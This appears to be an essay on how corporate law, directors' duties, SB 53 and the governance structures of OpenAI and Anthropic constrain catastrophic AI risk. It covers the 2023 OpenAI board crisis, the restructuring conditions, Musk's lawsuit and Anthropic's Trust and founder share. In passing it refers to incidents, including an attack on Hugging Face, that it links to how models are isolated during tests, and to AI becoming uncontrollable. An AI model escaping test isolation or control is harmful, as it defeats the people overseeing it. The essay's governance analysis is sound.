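Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion is considering a release that would likely add $50 billion to its value but has a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $100 trillion of damage to everybody else. The company's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the release looks profitable. The expected loss to outsiders is $1 trillion, but the directors could leave most of that out of their calculation because a company cannot lose more than it has. Shareholders also could not sue over a release that killed everyone.

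### What a statute adds

Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A statute on AI safety can therefore turn a business risk that the board may accept into a legal requirement that it must ensure the company follows. Blue Bell's directors were in this position because food safety was a legal matter as well as a business one. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) quotes a description of food safety as the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" for a food company.

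SB 53, the California law that penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, could do the same for AI. Suppose directors learn through the company's whistleblower channel that outside testers got six days with a model instead of the 20 promised in the framework. If they knowingly let this happen again, they cannot defend themselves by arguing that an early launch was worth more than the maximum fine of $1 million. Shareholders would probably be more interested in suing over a breach of the EU AI Act, because a fine of up to 3% of turnover would give them a large loss to recover for the company.

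But SB 53 sets no limit on risk, so a director worried about her own liability has the same reason as the company's lawyers to prefer a vague framework.

### Directors' duties as AI regulation

Courts have given the broad principles of "care" and "loyalty" meaning case by case, much as the FSA did with fairness. *Directors' duties and AI regulation* (2024), an article in the Griffith Law Review, argues that these duties already help to regulate AI, because boards influence how companies develop and use it. People broadly accept the duties, and judges can adapt them to new facts and changing social attitudes. Judges also have long experience of working out afterwards how an opaque organisation came to do something, which could help when part of the explanation lies in an AI system. The case for relying on these duties is good for harms like biased lending, where other boards can learn from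 one company's failure, but much weaker for a harm that must not happen even once.

Petrin expects lawsuits by injured outsiders to supply some of the missing detail. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. A US court found that Google and Character Technologies owed a duty to take precautions when they released a chatbot that allegedly caused a child's suicide. Once a court has treated such a harm as a company's responsibility, directors of other companies cannot easily claim they had no warning. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately addictive design, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards would do about that finding.

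This partly solves the problem of outsiders, because a harm to them that the company must pay for also harms the company. It also suggests how the oversight duty could apply to long-term AI risk before any catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, California's lawsuit over it and the similar incidents at Anthropic and Google are red flags for every frontier developer. A director who has not since asked how her company isolates its models during tests would have trouble justifying that failure. An unprecedented danger may come without such a warning, and Petrin acknowledges that a breach is harder to prove when managers could hardly have foreseen the harm. He thinks courts may eventually judge the company as a whole and give little weight to managers' personal fault, which is nearly the opposite of the idea behind Britain's Senior Managers regime.

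Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, ask why courts should defer to a board that relies on AI. Courts defer on the assumption that directors have exercised judgement. If directors have merely accepted the output of a system they do not understand, the business judgment rule may protect "abdication". The EU AI Act does not regulate boards, but companies that comply with it have to document risks and keep people in charge of some AI systems. Those records could help a judge decide whether anyone exercised judgement, but directors may treat a complete set of documents as a substitute for thinking.

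Montagnani and Passador write mainly about companies that use AI to manage staff, grant credit or model risks, but AI developers face a similar problem. If a board approves a new model because an older model assessed it as safe, a judge could reasonably ask which person examined that assessment and what would have changed their mind.

### Companies with a public purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to be public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to consider outsiders. A public benefit corporation can make profits for its shareholders like any other company, but it also commits itself in its certificate of incorporation to a named public benefit. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. In the trillion-dollar example, they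 would have to consider the $100 trillion of damage as well as the company's own loss.

The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They comply if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. This standard is almost the same as the business judgment rule. Directors also owe no legal duty to the members of the public whose interests they weigh.

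Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at an unlisted company they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, so 2% was worth about $17 billion. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so roughly 20,600 shares would meet the threshold at that price. A foundation worried about AI risk could afford that, but the legal standard is very forgiving to directors, and the foundation could not normally challenge decisions made before it bought the shares.

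A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024.

### OpenAI's five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states that its primary duty is to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with and start helping another project that shares its values and cares about safety, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

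In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control and had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He returned as chief executive five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

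OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that was of little use once most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The episode does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that no board can put safety before profit. The directors did not publicly accuse Altman of any particular dangerous decision, and they explained very little to the staff. A board with a specific and frightening test result might have kept more employees on its side.

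Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor, drew lessons from the episode in a Harvard Business Review article, which Board Agenda summarised in December 2023. He argues that a company serious about a social purpose must restrain its executives as well as its investors. Directors also need a reason to pursue that purpose, which independence alone does not give them. Even then he expects "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales' term for the profit motive gradually weakening other aims, and says nobody has yet designed a company that reliably prevents it. He recommends making safety profitable where possible and appointing directors who see the risks differently from the developers. But he thinks governments must take over regulating catastrophic risks, because it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug" if AI became uncontrollable.

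Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help in the meantime. This seems right, since a board can stop a launch in an afternoon, while a regulator may not know that the model exists. But a board cannot stop a competitor's launch.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Because OpenAI was a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in its future. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

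OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Both officials pressed it to reconsider, and in May 2025 OpenAI (2025) confirmed in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would remain in control. In October they agreed not to oppose a revised plan, under which the business became a public benefit corporation. Their main conditions appear in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

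- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest".
- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
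- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a weakening of its own right to appoint directors.

The mission-only rule is much stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. In the trillion-dollar example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $50 billion gain.

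The directors might still approve the release. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that it can't do so without releasing the model. The rule permits that argument because it concerns the mission. Anthropic used much the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The rule also covers only "safety and security issues", so if executives present a launch as a matter of price and timing, somebody has to notice that it also raises a safety issue for the rule to apply.

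Kolter's committee is the more practical safeguard because it can stop a release directly. The conditions guarantee the committee this power, but its members could still decide not to use it.

The two boards may also have nearly the same members. Delaware requires only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the corporation's board. If all the others sit on both, the nonprofit's directors would largely be deciding whether to remove themselves when they consider removing the corporation's directors. California addresses this with yearly training for these directors on the duties they owe to each board, taught partly by the corporation's own chief compliance officer.

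California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI does not meet the conditions. The 21 days' notice gives an official who dislikes a proposed change time to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a judge to stop it, but not the power to veto it.

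Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions won by the officials and called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but said the restructuring was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

The conditions did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face a year later, and the press did not report the memorandum among the grounds for California's lawsuit. The memorandum may have been the wrong tool, because it sets out who may stop a release but contains no standards for isolating a model during a test.

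### Musk goes to court

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and now runs a competitor, tried to enforce the mission himself by suing in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves at a charity's expense. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

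*OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO* (Seetharaman, Stempel and Bensinger, 2026) describes how the case ended on 18 May 2026. After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his main claim, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about its plans for longer than that. The verdict was only advisory, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

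The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. It might not have reversed the restructuring even if Musk had sued in time. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge had been very hesitant to undo the work of public officials. If other judges are as hesitant, the attorneys general may in practice have made the final decision. They also considered more than safety, since the first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state.

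### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI and gave their company a different structure. It is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, exists to keep the company to that purpose. It is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have no financial stake in the company and come from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust holds one special share, which earns nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

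When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in autumn 2026, it disclosed in its filings another special share, which the co-founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, so other shareholders cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

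The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and it seems unable to directly stop a release either. If the trustees learned on Monday that the company would release a dangerous model on Friday, and the current directors refused to intervene, the trustees would have to agree among themselves, remove some directors, find replacements willing to join during a crisis, and wait for them to vote. OpenAI's safety committee could order a halt at a single meeting. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

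The founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

The Trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the majority, the founders could block such a change but would need other shareholders' help to make one. The company has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share passes to somebody with no commitment to its mission, in which case the directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on public benefit.

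### Protection from whom?

Anthropic argues that this structure lets it put its mission ahead of market pressure. When trading began on 19 November, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may hurt the share price (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes both passages). The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, so they have less to gain from a reckless launch than most founders would. Still, each had shares worth more than $20 billion after the listing, so the fifth they keep would be worth more than $4 billion.

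An open letter that week called on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September, told protesters outside its headquarters that the technology was threatening their lives. He objects to what the company is building and wants a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, so no share structure would satisfy him.

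A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that the founders' votes protect them from worried shareholders as well as greedy ones. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised policy issues at its annual meetings, and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's founders could similarly vote down a shareholder proposal about loss of control of AI.

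The Trust could then replace a majority of the board, but the founders also have some influence over who sits on it. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee.

The events of November 2023 worried Anthropic's investors and customers, who asked whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. That may have reassured the investors, but the Trust would be much less useful if safety-minded directors could never remove the chief executive. Directors who tried would face employees whose shares had made them rich and a company with about $900 billion of computing to pay for.

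### Which promises can an outsider enforce?

| Promise | Who can go to court over it |
|---|---|
| Directors will oversee the company in good faith | A shareholder, on the company's behalf |
| Directors of a public benefit corporation will balance profit against other interests | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or with $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less |
| OpenAI's directors will consider only the mission in safety decisions | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
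| OpenAI will help a careful competitor that is close to building artificial general intelligence | Probably nobody, though an attorney general could cite the charter as evidence of what the mission means |
| Anthropic's trustees will serve the Trust's purpose | The company and some large, long-standing shareholders, under the terms its designers described in 2023 |
| A large developer will follow its published safety framework | California's attorney general, under SB 53 |
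| A company's share prospectus is accurate | Investors who bought the shares and lost money, and the federal securities regulator |

Members of the public who own no shares generally cannot enforce any of these promises. They can sue for compensation if an AI system injures them, and can try to persuade an attorney general to act. Even Musk, who had been one of OpenAI's main donors and could afford a long trial, did not get a ruling on the mission.

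Anthropic's listing lets many more people sue, because investors can bring a claim over a materially false statement in a prospectus. Such a claim concerns whether the company described itself accurately, not whether it was safe. If a listed AI company tells investors that its safety committee reviews every release, but the committee has been skipping some, a shareholder who loses money when this comes out has a good case. As under SB 53, she would have little to sue over if the company had openly announced that the committee would no longer review every release.
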